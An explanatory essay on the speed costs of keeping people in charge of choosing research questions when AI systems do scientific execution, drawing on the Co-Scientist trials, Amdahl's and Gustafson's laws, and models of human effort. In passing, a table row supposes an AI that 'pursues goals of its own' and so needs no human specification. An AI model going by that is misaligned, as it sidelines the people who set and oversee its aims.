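# What it costs to keep humans choosing the questions in AI-accelerated science

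## What does it mean for people to set the problems, and what could that cost?

Every piece of research starts with a decision about what to find out. Scientists make that decision within limits set by funders and employers, and until a few years ago they also did nearly all the work that followed. Now AI research systems, which are built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), can carry out several stages of research, alone or with people. They may search the literature, propose explanations, write and run code, prove theorems or plan experiments. Some can also propose what to study next. People could let these systems decide what to study, or could keep that decision and hand over the rest.

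Problem-setting means deciding which research question someone works on and what would count as an answer. Execution is all the work that follows: reading, designing, computing, experimenting, proving and writing. Keeping problem-setting with people holds science back if they choose questions more slowly than the machines work, or choose worse ones. How much it does so depends on exactly which decisions people keep.

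### The Penadés case

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, has worked for more than twenty years on stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that spread to other bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. This DNA can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A phage has a head, or capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a particular kind of bacterium. One family of the DNA Penadés studies, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but no tails. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that his group found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different bacteria, including one in seven species across five genera. This was odd because a phage tail typically fits a single species or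 even a single strain.

The group eventually worked out how the DNA moves between species. Cf-PICIs leave the burst cell as tailless capsids, which cannot infect anything. Phages produce more tails than they use, and the capsids pick up the spare ones, including those from phages that infect other species. The tail a capsid picks up determines which species its DNA can enter next.

Before the result was public, Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa gave the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rework the best. Costa had already tried the system on a 70-year-old puzzle about conjugation, another way bacteria pass on DNA. It returned five hypotheses, but according to Levey, in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the researchers realised that checking them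 could take years. A question with a known but unpublished answer made a quicker test. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system had only the research question, the introduction and the reference list to work from. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages.

The group had needed most of a decade, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the early insight would have saved "years". Costa gave a lower estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a podcast episode with both scientists. He guessed that perhaps half of the experiments would have failed instead of 90%, which would have saved six months to a year. Neither figure is a measurement, but Costa's is more useful because it covers only the work that a good early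 hypothesis would have made unnecessary.

Penadés set the problem. Co-Scientist did part of the execution, the reading and reasoning that ends in a hypothesis. Penadés and colleagues did the validation, which means testing a hypothesis against the world by experiment, measurement or trial. In the laboratory, they deleted genes from a *Klebsiella* strain and its phages, photographed the tailless capsids under an electron microscope, and mixed them with tails from *E. coli* phages to see which species the DNA could then enter. Review differs from validation in that a person reads and judges. When Penadés and Costa went through the five hypotheses, they carried out a review of questions, the kind of check that comes before work on an idea begins. Journal referees who read the finished paper carry out a review of results.

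Co-Scientist had only part of the answer to work out for itself, because Penadés's group had already published half of it in January 2023. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) showed that cf-PICIs need nothing from a phage except its tail, and *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary in the same issue, repeated the point. Both described cf-PICIs taking tails from a "helper" phage, the one that activates them. The new part was that the capsids leave the cell without tails and can join the tails of phages from other species. This remaining step was short because phage biologists have long known that the tail determines the host.

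Penadés largely accepts this. "Everything was there", he said on The Cognitive Revolution, and his group had missed it because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete particle. He replies that the other AI systems they tried had the same input and did not find the answer. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, add that some of the lower-ranked hypotheses opened new lines of research in the lab. But Co-Scientist described the final picture but not the mechanism, and Penadés found its answer worthless when the researchers asked how the particles could form. In a later trial with another unpublished result, on small DNA molecules called plasmids, its hypotheses followed most of the literature in treating plasmids as selfish, and were wrong.

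The case is good evidence that, by early 2025, an AI system could connect published findings once an expert had pointed it at the gap between them. It doesn't show whether the system would have found the gap itself, because people supplied the question in all of these trials. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Penadés said that asking the question is "the most valuable thing" and that he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

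One of Co-Scientist's runner-up hypotheses was that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation. Neither Penadés nor Costa, who specializes in conjugation, had considered this, and the lab has begun to investigate it. A hypothesis offered in answer to one question became a new question, which people helped set only by deciding to pursue it.

### Four levels of choice

Research involves choices of very different sizes. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, notes that funding agencies choose proposals, and scientists choose which idea to pursue, which hypothesis to test and which experiments to run. Four levels are enough here: the aim, the question, the hypothesis and the next experiment.

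Aims, questions, hypotheses and experiments differ most in how often someone has to choose them. Penadés has kept roughly the same aim for two decades and pondered this question for about ten years. Hypotheses came up five at a time, and there were too many experiments to remember. To find out which dormant phage was activating a cf-PICI in one *E. coli* strain, a student removed about six candidates one by one. The group also tried a long series of recipient strains before it understood why nothing was transferring.

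Suppose an AI research system needs 100 days for a project with one question, five hypotheses and 100 experiments. Also suppose that each decision left to a person stops the work for a day, and that each aim covers ten such projects. The numbers are invented, and only the differences between the rows matter.

| What people choose | Example from the Penadés case | Human decisions per project | Days added to 100 |
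|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Understand how resistance genes spread | One for every ten projects | 0.1 |
| The question | How do cf-PICIs reach so many species? | 1 | 1 |
| The hypothesis | They pick up tails from different phages | 5 | 5 |
| The next experiment | Mix tailless capsids with *E. coli* phage tails | 100 | 100 |

"Humans set the problems" could describe any row of this table, from the top row, where the policy adds almost no time to the project, to the bottom row, where it doubles the project's length.

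A day per decision is of course too uniform. A funder may argue for a year over an aim, while a scientist can approve a routine experiment in a minute. People can also decide in batches. When Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, they first confined the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types. Oncologists then went through its thirty top-ranked candidates for the disease together and sent five to the laboratory, where three of them inhibited the cancer cells. People held every level of choice in that project, yet the system did not have to stop thirty times. (Eric Drexler, who writes on the long-term future of AI, would call setting the objectives guidance, as opposed to participation inside the work loop or monitoring from outside it.)

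The same human delay also matters more when the machines are faster. If the imagined project took ten days instead of 100, the one day spent on the question would add 10% instead of 1%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process left at its old speed limits how much the whole can speed up.

### Four kinds of cost

The table covers only delay, which is one of four costs. Turnaround, the time from setting a question to having its answer, grows whenever work stops for a person to pick a hypothesis or approve an experiment. When each question depends on the answer to the last, the time people spend framing questions also lengthens the whole line of research.

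Throughput is the number of questions answered per unit of time across all projects. It can stay high even when turnaround is slow, because the machines can work on another project while one waits a day for its human. Throughput falls when there are too few people to keep the machines busy. If the machines could answer ten questions a week but the only person in charge sets two, they answer eight fewer than they could. Four more people working at the same speed would close that gap, but they would not shorten the wait within a single project.

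Having people choose the questions takes experts' time away from their own research, even if no machine ever stands idle. Quanta Magazine reports that after their trials, Penadés and Costa asked doctoral students and postdocs to go through Co-Scientist's output for ideas worth testing. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that one made-up claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and that catching it can take a scientist with deep expertise.

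The remaining cost is the discoveries people miss by choosing badly. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring, picked two candidates from his own reading and experience, and neither helped in tests on live human liver cells. Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist picked did help. Five drugs are far too few to establish who chooses better, and Gottweis and colleagues note that experts had selected which of the system's top-ranked hypotheses to pursue. The plasmid trial favored the scientists, who knew something that the weight of the literature obscured. If people choose better than the machine, letting them choose gains discoveries, so this cost can be negative.

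Each of the four costs is a difference between human problem-setting and some alternative, so its size depends on the alternative chosen. The fair comparison is with the same AI choosing its own problems, with the same laboratories and budget. Human problem-setting would seem to cost nothing if we compared it with science before AI, since almost any use of these systems is faster than none. Comparing it with some better future system would overstate the costs, because they would then include the shortcomings of today's software.

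This comparison excludes much of the time and effort that might otherwise be attributed to human choice. Lab time doesn't count, because cells grow no faster when a machine chose the question, and Google DeepMind concedes that for much of science "the lab sets the pace". The AI's own choosing takes time too, so if a system needed two days to settle on a hypothesis and a scientist needed three, human choice would add one day. Reviewing results mostly doesn't count either, since people will want to check an important answer whether or not they posed the question. But review draws on the same experts, so a lab that is short of reviewers may also be short of people to set problems.

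People might accept the remaining burden for the sake of safety or accountability. Some safety proposals would not let scientific AI choose its own aims, on the reasoning that a system that works only on what people ask has less occasion to pursue something they would object to. Tan appeals to accountability, arguing that what counts as an important problem reflects human values and that an AI cannot answer for its choice even if it chooses well. The safety argument mainly supports human control over aims, where such control is least burdensome, whereas Tan wants people to go on selecting throughout a project, down to which hypotheses to pursue and which to abandon. That would be much more burdensome, and accountability may not require it, since the head of a laboratory already answers for experiments that students designed and ran without asking.

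## How much does one slow human step limit the speed-up?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and a person spends one of them choosing the question. If AI does the other 99 days' work 100 times faster, that work takes just under a day, and the whole project takes just under two. The project is then about 50 times faster, not 100, because choosing the question still takes a day, which is now about half the total time.

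Amdahl's law is the general form of this sum. Call the human share h, meaning the fraction of the project's original duration taken by steps that stay human and get no faster. The rest of the project, 1 − h, runs s times faster. If the old duration counts as 1, the new duration is h + (1 − h)/s, and the speed-up S is the old duration divided by the new one:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/h. A human share of 5% therefore caps the speed-up at 20 times, however fast the machines become.

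| Human share of the original project | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 10 |

In the top row, AI also chooses the question, and speeds up that step as much as the rest. Compared with that row, a human share of 1% loses little of the speed-up when the machines are ten times faster, but about half of it when they are a hundred times faster. The human step takes up half the new schedule when h equals 1/(1 + s), so the faster the machines get, the smaller the human share has to be to keep most of the speed-up.

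Far beyond that point, faster machines add little to the overall speed-up. With a human share of 10% and everything else 100 times faster, doubling the machines' speed would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the time the person takes would raise it to 17.

The law comes from a defence of single-processor computers, which Amdahl (1967) made without equations when others wanted to link many processors together. About 40% of executed instructions were data housekeeping, which seemed to require sequential processing. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share but would almost certainly not cut it by two-thirds, which limited the gain from extra processors to five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

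### What else is slow

In most research the choice of question is not the only step that resists speeding up. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the same arithmetic into months, with biology as the slow part:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

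They apply it to an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate. Cognitive work such as reading, planning, analysis and writing takes 24 months, and laboratory work takes 12. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for cells to grow or tumours to develop, which no machine can shorten. The team assumes that very advanced AI would make cognitive work 100 times faster and the other nine laboratory months 25 times faster. Cognitive work then takes 0.24 months and the faster laboratory work 0.36, but the biological wait still takes three. The whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and the wait's share of the total rises from 8% to 83%.

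Those factors are closer to a best case than a forecast. The team drew them from the upper range of 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications, many of which concern a single task. One speed-up comes from PaperQA2, a literature system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Most of the eight senior researchers the team surveyed thought the factors were too high for designing and running experiments. For 2025 AI, the team assumes a factor of two for both kinds of work, which gives a project length of 19.5 months.

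Hebenstreit and colleagues include no fixed human step in this example, but we can add one. Suppose a person spends one of the 24 cognitive months choosing the question, and that this still takes a month however capable the AI is. The right-hand column below and the two projects without biology are additions to their example.

| Project | AI speeds up all it can | One month stays human |
|---|---|---|
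| 36 months, AI twice as fast | 19.5 months (1.85 times faster) | 20 months (1.8 times) |
| 36 months, AI 100 and 25 times as fast | 3.6 months (10 times) | 4.6 months (7.8 times) |
| The same without the three biological months | 0.6 months (55 times) | 1.6 months (21 times) |
| Only the 24 cognitive months | 0.24 months (100 times) | 1.2 months (20 times) |

With the advanced AI, the person adds almost exactly one month in every row. That month makes the project about a quarter longer if it has to wait for biology, and more than two and a half times as long if it doesn't. Knowing that people take up 3% or 4% of a project's time is therefore not enough to tell how much their choice slows it, because that depends on what else is slow.

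In much of biomedicine, many other steps are slow too. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, uses Amdahl's law to show that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses takes 5% of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster saves less than 5%. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, recruiting patients can take years, and mouse breeding, ethics approvals and peer review add further delays. In such a project, having a person rather than a machine pick the question would make little difference to the schedule.

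Some of these delays can be shortened, however. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It achieved this mostly by reorganising the laboratory, which has its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. If a scientist took a week to decide what to test next there, that decision would be by far the slowest step. Software faces even fewer delays. Oettl (2026) notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that drugs and chips need physical tests, whereas AI can go from question to tested software thousands of times without any.

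Choosing the next question may also add no delay if scientists do it during slow laboratory work. The formula adds the durations together, as if each step had to finish before the next began. In the 36-month example, a scientist could do the month of choosing during the three months of waiting for cells to grow without delaying the project, as long as the next question doesn't depend on the result. It often does, but the scientist can still decide in advance what to ask if the experiment works and what to ask if it fails.

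### Running many projects at once

Everything so far concerns turnaround. Throughput follows different arithmetic, because a person can choose a second question while the machines work on the first.

If choosing a question takes a days and execution takes b days, one person can choose b/a further questions during each execution. That person can therefore keep 1 + b/a projects going, including the one whose question is still being chosen. If a is 1 and b is 20, that makes 21 projects. The first answer comes back as the person finishes choosing the twenty-first question. The laboratory then gets one answer a day, although each project takes 21 days.

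If the AI becomes 20 times faster, so that b is 1, turnaround falls from 21 days to two. The person can now keep only two projects going at a time, and the laboratory still gets one answer a day because the person still sets one question a day. A person who does nothing but choose questions starts 1/a projects a day, however fast the AI is.

How much throughput is lost depends on how many machines are waiting for a question. Imagine a laboratory with five AI systems that each handle one project at a time, and a person who sets one question a day. If execution takes 20 days, the five systems together finish a project every four days, so the person easily keeps up and human choice doesn't reduce throughput. If execution takes one day, the systems could finish five projects a day, but four of them stand idle because they get only one question.

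Engineers have used this calculation for years to work out how many robots one operator can manage. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) call this number "fanout" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. It equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls too low, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the operator can manage four robots.

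Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator could then have a higher fanout, looking after more robots, without getting more done. Likewise, the drop from 21 projects to two in the example above is no loss, because the faster AI needs fewer projects in progress to still deliver one answer a day.

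The formula assumes fixed times and an operator who never hesitates. In simulations, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team depended on variation in the times and the order in which the operator attended to robots, and always equalled or exceeded the usual estimate. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which took account of human judgement, found instead that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people managed, because people misjudged how long a robot could work alone. The second study seems the better guide to research. A scientist who doesn't trust an AI system to run for 20 days will check it after three, and each check takes time away from choosing the next question. If the same person must also read every answer, *a* has to include the reading time too, or unread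 answers will pile up.

All the time a human step takes, including waiting, adds to turnaround, but only the working time limits throughput. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, one study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Only those six hours limit how many papers a reviewer can handle. Similarly, a scientist who answers an AI system's query after a long weekend may have spent ten minutes thinking about it. Much of the delay from human problem-setting could be waiting time like this, which quicker replies would remove without reducing the time people spend thinking.

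Published speed-ups for machines also often mix the two measures. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist would need about half a day for each, so the system had roughly 40 times the throughput. But it ran 16 samples at once, and each batch took about four and a half hours, so a single result arrived at most about three times faster than a chemist's would. If laboratory work in the 36-month project became three times faster instead of 25 times, the project would take 6.2 months, and a month of human choice would lengthen it by 16% instead of a quarter.

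### Bigger questions

Once a person is choosing questions full-time, a laboratory can raise its output by having more people choose questions or by doing more work on each question. Gustafson's law, the standard reply to Amdahl's law, describes the second option.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. On three physics simulations it ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than a single processor would have. The serial share of these programs was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger computer rarely run the old problem faster. They run a bigger problem in the same time, with a finer grid or more time steps, while the serial work of loading the program and starting it up stays much the same. In the notation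 used here, with h′ for the human share of the new duration, his formula is:

S = h′ + (1 − h′) × s

In the earlier example of a 100-day project, a person spends one day choosing the question. Instead of finishing in two days, the laboratory could spend the full 100 days on a question that needs a hundred times as much execution. That project would previously have taken 9,901 days, so the speed-up would be about 99, and the person would still spend only one day choosing.

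The two laws agree. Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) argues that they are identical and that the long dispute between their supporters rested on a misunderstanding. In the research example, the human step takes one day, which is 1% of the original 100 days but 50% of the shortened project. Putting 50% into Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of about 50, the same as Amdahl's formula gives with 1%. A laboratory that reports spending half of each project on human decisions may therefore have the same human step as one that reports 1%, if the first measured after its machines got faster and the second measured before.

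Gustafson adds the claim that people will use faster machines to attempt more. In the leukaemia study with Co-Scientist, for example, the drugs and cancer types that the researchers chose gave the system more than 78,000 possible pairings at once. But a question that needs a hundred times the work is not always worth a hundred times as much. If the best drug was probably among the 2,300 that the system considered, searching 230,000 would add little. Larger questions may also take longer to frame, so the human step would grow with the project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models AI-assisted work with the same structure as Amdahl's law, and accepts Gustafson's way around the limit only for routine problems.

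### When one step can replace another

Amdahl's law would overstate how much human choice slows research if faster execution made some of the choosing unnecessary. Checking all five of Co-Scientist's hypotheses about conjugation could have taken years, so someone would have had to choose which to test. If each check took an afternoon, the researchers could test all five without choosing, and the human step would also get shorter.

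This works better for hypotheses than for questions, because the list of possible questions is endless, unlike a list of five hypotheses, and running an experiment doesn't show whether its answer was worth having. Machines can still shorten the search for a question while people make the choice. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe a study in which an algorithm altered police photographs of defendants in whatever way made judges more likely to release the defendants before trial. People then compared the pairs of photographs and named the differences. These included how well-groomed the defendant looked, which is fairly intuitive, and how full the face was, which few people would have thought to ask about.

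Economists use a single number to describe how far one step can make up for another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats research as a set of linked tasks whose combined output is a kind of average of their separate outputs, and the number θ determines which kind. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks count most, and this is Amdahl's law. When θ is minus infinity, the worst task alone determines the result. If the human share is 5% and everything else becomes 100 times faster, research speeds up about 95 times with the ordinary average, about 17 times with the harmonic mean, and not at all when θ is minus infinity.

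| Kind of average | θ | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 1 | 95 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 |
| Harmonic mean (Amdahl's law) | −1 | 17 |
| Slowest task only | −∞ | 1 |

The best available estimates are near the Amdahl case. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were negative in every field and close to −1 in the median field. They describe how the contributions of different people combine, so they are only indirect evidence about people and machines.

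Jones also argues from experience. A computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. If tasks could easily replace one another, we should have seen a similar speed-up. This argument is persuasive about calculation, which was always a small part of the work. It is a weaker guide to AI that can carry out nearly all of execution, because far fewer slow tasks would remain to hold research back.

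Jones's model also allows a larger speed-up than Amdahl's law because, when machines make some tasks cheap, a laboratory can spend the savings on the tasks that are still slow. Jones supposes that a third of a research budget goes on machines and that these become infinitely productive, with θ at −1. Progress then becomes 2.25 times as fast, whereas Amdahl's law would allow only 1.5 times. If infinitely capable AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do, the limit rises to 4 times, and if it takes over 90% of them, to 225 times.

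Each of these caps is the square of Amdahl's cap. In the last case, the tasks left to people originally used a fifteenth of the budget, so Amdahl's cap would be 15. Jones's cap is 15 times 15, or 225, because every remaining human task also gets 15 times as much money.

For problem-setting, this could recover a good part of the loss. If choosing questions takes 5% of a laboratory's spending and everything else becomes 100 times as productive, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 48 instead of 17. The laboratory would have to spend about seven times as much on choosing as before. Jones takes wages as given, so this assumes the laboratory can hire seven times as many capable people without driving up their pay. One laboratory might manage that, but all of science could not do it at once unless the scientists whose execution work AI takes over moved to choosing questions. The gain is also mainly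 in throughput, because seven people cannot choose a single question in a seventh of the time.

The model by Agrawal and colleagues seems at first to remove the limit. It treats a research team's productivity as the product of four numbers: how often the team comes up with a question, how often it finds an idea to answer it, how good its experimental designs are, and how fast it runs tests. Because these numbers are multiplied, a slow step doesn't cap the total speed-up as it does in Amdahl's law. If testing becomes 100 times faster, productivity rises 100 times, even if people keep raising questions at the same rate.

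The explanation is that they count discoveries per scientist and assume that each team has just enough scientists to run its tests in the time available. With faster testing, the team needs fewer scientists, so each one accounts for more discoveries. The team discovers no more than before, because it can never have more answers than questions. If a team of 100 shrinks to one, science gets its hundredfold gain only if each of the other 99 finds a question of their own.

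## Does the human work grow as machines do more research?

Amdahl's law takes the human share of a project as given, and Gustafson's way around the limit assumes that the human step doesn't get longer as projects grow. If a project with a hundred times as much execution also needed a hundred times as much human time, much of the gain from attempting bigger projects would disappear.

Suppose the machines in the earlier 100-day project get faster and the laboratory picks a project big enough to keep them busy for 99 days.

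| Machines' speed | Speed-up if the person still needs one day | Speed-up if human time grows with the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 times faster | 990 | 91 |

### Oversight from outside the loop

The best-known argument that humans can direct AI research without slowing it comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was answering the worry that if people slow AI research down, developers under competitive pressure will remove them, along with whatever safety they provided. Drexler distinguishes three human roles, participation, guidance and monitoring, and argues that only participation can cause delay, because it takes place inside the research loop. An engineer who must approve each new training method before the next test starts is participating. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things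 like information flows, resources and the abilities of new components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

Human guidance doesn't delay research if the research never waits for it. For example, an automated laboratory might test a thousand training methods a day. Once a week, people try out the best ones in real applications and report which were useful. The laboratory's software uses the latest report to move computing power to more promising work, and keeps using it until the next one arrives. If the machines double their speed, people can still report once a week.

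However, the guidance may be out of date. A laboratory that becomes a thousand times faster does a thousand times as much work between meetings, and if it has misunderstood the objective, all that work is wasted. Drexler's argument shows that the machines need not wait for guidance, but it doesn't show that a fixed amount of guidance will always be enough.

Drexler also limits the argument to basic AI technology, such as algorithms, training methods and research tools. This research can run without interacting with the outside world, and a machine can often measure whether a new component is better than the old one. He expects many applications to need "iterative development with extensive human involvement", and leaves them out. Most of medicine would be among the applications he excludes.

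For applications, he expects AI to get more use out of each piece of human advice. A system could learn to predict what people would approve of, and consult them only when the question probably matters to them and its prediction is uncertain. Other systems could then learn from the same answer. In engineering design, he adds, finding out what people want is part of the job, so the time spent on it isn't entirely wasted.

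### Effort in proportion to the task

Jacky Liang begins *The Novelty Bottleneck* with a common experience among people who use coding agents: the agents make them faster, but twice the task still means about twice the human effort. Liang's model divides a task into E small decisions, and human effort H into four parts. People specify what they want, verify the output, correct errors, and decompose the task into pieces the AI can handle. The formula is:

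H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν (nu) is the novelty fraction, the share of decisions that the AI cannot infer and a person must supply. The other three terms are the average effort per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing. One unit is the effort of specifying one decision. If a task has 1,000 decisions, the AI cannot infer 10% of them, and the other three terms add up to 0.1, the person does 200 units of work. At the same rates, a task with 10,000 decisions takes 2,000 units. A better AI might halve both figures, but the larger task would still take ten times as much human effort.

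Longer tasks need more human correction because small errors accumulate. Liang treats these errors as a random walk, in which the typical distance from the intended path grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each step strays by about 0.1 and the person can tolerate a total deviation of 1, someone has to intervene about every 100 steps. A task of 10,000 steps then needs about 100 interventions, and one of 20,000 needs about 200.

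The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang describes what would happen if each one failed.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on human effort, according to Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One high-level choice settles many smaller ones | Much less specifying, but it still grows almost as fast as the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant | The AI gets some novel decisions right, perhaps 70% of the time | Less effort, but still proportional |
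| Verifying means inspecting the output | Tests or formal verification do the checking | Verifying can become constant |
| People know what they want from the start | They find out during the work | At least proportional |
| | The AI pursues goals of its own | No specifying at all |
| The AI does not learn during a task | It needs fewer answers as it goes along | Specifying grows only with the logarithm of the task |

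Liang concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the task if any of the four terms is above zero. If all four are zero, effort is constant, and a person has nothing more to do after stating the goal.

Liang acknowledges that the model assumes proportionality, calling the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". If each decision takes a fixed average amount of human effort, ten times as many decisions will always take ten times as much effort. The model's assumptions also explain why it predicts either proportional or constant effort, with nothing in between. If the novelty fraction shrank as tasks got larger, human effort would grow more slowly than the task without levelling off. Liang calls the absence of such an intermediate case the prediction "most likely to be wrong".

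The simulations cannot settle the question, because they follow the same rules. A program goes through tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, labels each decision novel or routine with a fixed probability, and counts the human effort of specifying, inspecting and correcting. These rules make human effort almost exactly proportional to the number of decisions.

The simulations are more informative about how much a better AI would help. With a novelty fraction of 30%, a more capable agent that catches most of its own errors cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. In a separate simulation, a person spends 1.05 units of effort per decision with an agent that can guess nothing of what they want, and 0.06 units with one that can guess 99% of it. The person could therefore direct about 17 times as much work with the second agent as with the first for the same effort.

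This matters because projects will probably grow while the agents improve. Liang calculates how often a person must check an agent to keep an 80% chance that it has made no error since the last check. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the person must check every 22 steps, and at 99.9%, every 223. A task of 1,000 steps therefore needs about 45 checks with the first agent and four with the second. Liang stresses that each such gain in reliability takes about as much engineering as the last. But if reliability improves faster than projects grow, the person's work shrinks, even though at any given moment it is proportional to the task's length.

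There is some evidence from programming that people intervene less as AI agents improve, but also that harder tasks require more human input. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, however, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures count interruptions and don't measure how long people spent on each one.

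### One sentence about liver fibrosis

Suppose someone tells an AI research system to "find a treatment for liver fibrosis", the scarring caused by chronic liver injury. The system could work on that for a year. Is the person's work finished once they have typed the instruction?

A single request can already start a long stretch of work. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users of its Codex agent had made at least one request that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. Some criteria also don't need to be spelled out. A request for a scarring "treatment" implies that the drug should reduce scarring without poisoning the patient. Gottweis and colleagues explain that Co-Scientist applies plausibility, novelty, testability and safety as default criteria. Once the criteria are in place, testing another thousand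 drugs against them requires no further human decisions.

But the sentence leaves a lot open. Would a drug that stops the scarring without reversing it be good enough? Would patients who still feel well tolerate the side effects of a cancer drug for years? Is a cheap, approved drug with a small benefit preferable to a new one that helps more but takes a decade to reach patients? People may not know their answers until they see an actual candidate. Liang calls these latent preferences and argues that more complex work involves more of them.

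Research on delegation supports the idea that such preferences are common. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) cites studies of crowdsourcing in which people who hand out tasks often start with only a vague sense of what they need, especially if the work is complex or creative. In science, the goal can also change during the work. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of solid battery materials, which must conduct ions well but also be stable and possible to manufacture. Researchers change how much weight they give each property as results come in, in ways that instructions written at the start could not fully anticipate.

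Gary Peltz's Stanford group, whose drug tests came up earlier, gave Co-Scientist a much narrower task in its liver fibrosis project. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked it for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. That choice excluded most other approaches before the system started. The researchers also chose to test the hypotheses on miniature livers grown from human stem cells, whose scar-producing cells glow. Co-Scientist proposed three types of protein to target, and the team tested drugs against each, including an approved cancer drug and newer compounds with fewer risks than their predecessors.

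So the human choices went far beyond one sentence, but most did not have to be repeated for each drug. The team assessed 25 drugs using the miniature livers, which let them measure scarring and toxicity together. One of the drugs chosen to test Co-Scientist's ideas failed to reduce scarring and was too toxic to develop further. The team did not have to decide again whether toxicity mattered, and would not have had to even with 25,000 drugs.

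New preferences seem more likely to appear when a project reaches a new kind of decision, such as which patients to treat in a trial, than when it repeats an old one. If so, the human work would grow with the variety of the research, which usually increases much more slowly than its volume. The liver project supports this only weakly, because it stopped at cells in a dish, before the team had to make the hardest choices about patients.

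### What would keep the human work small

The assumption that decisions are independent is most doubtful in the liver example. If every decision in a project opens up ten smaller ones, there is one at the top, ten below it, then a hundred, and so on. A person who makes only the decisions on the top two levels makes 11, whether the bottom level has a thousand or a million. But if one decision in ten on every level needs a person, a bottom level of a million needs 100,000 human decisions. Liang argues that branching keeps the human work growing almost as fast as the task, which is true only if the decisions that need people are spread through all the levels. If problem-setting means choosing aims and questions, those decisions are at the top levels.

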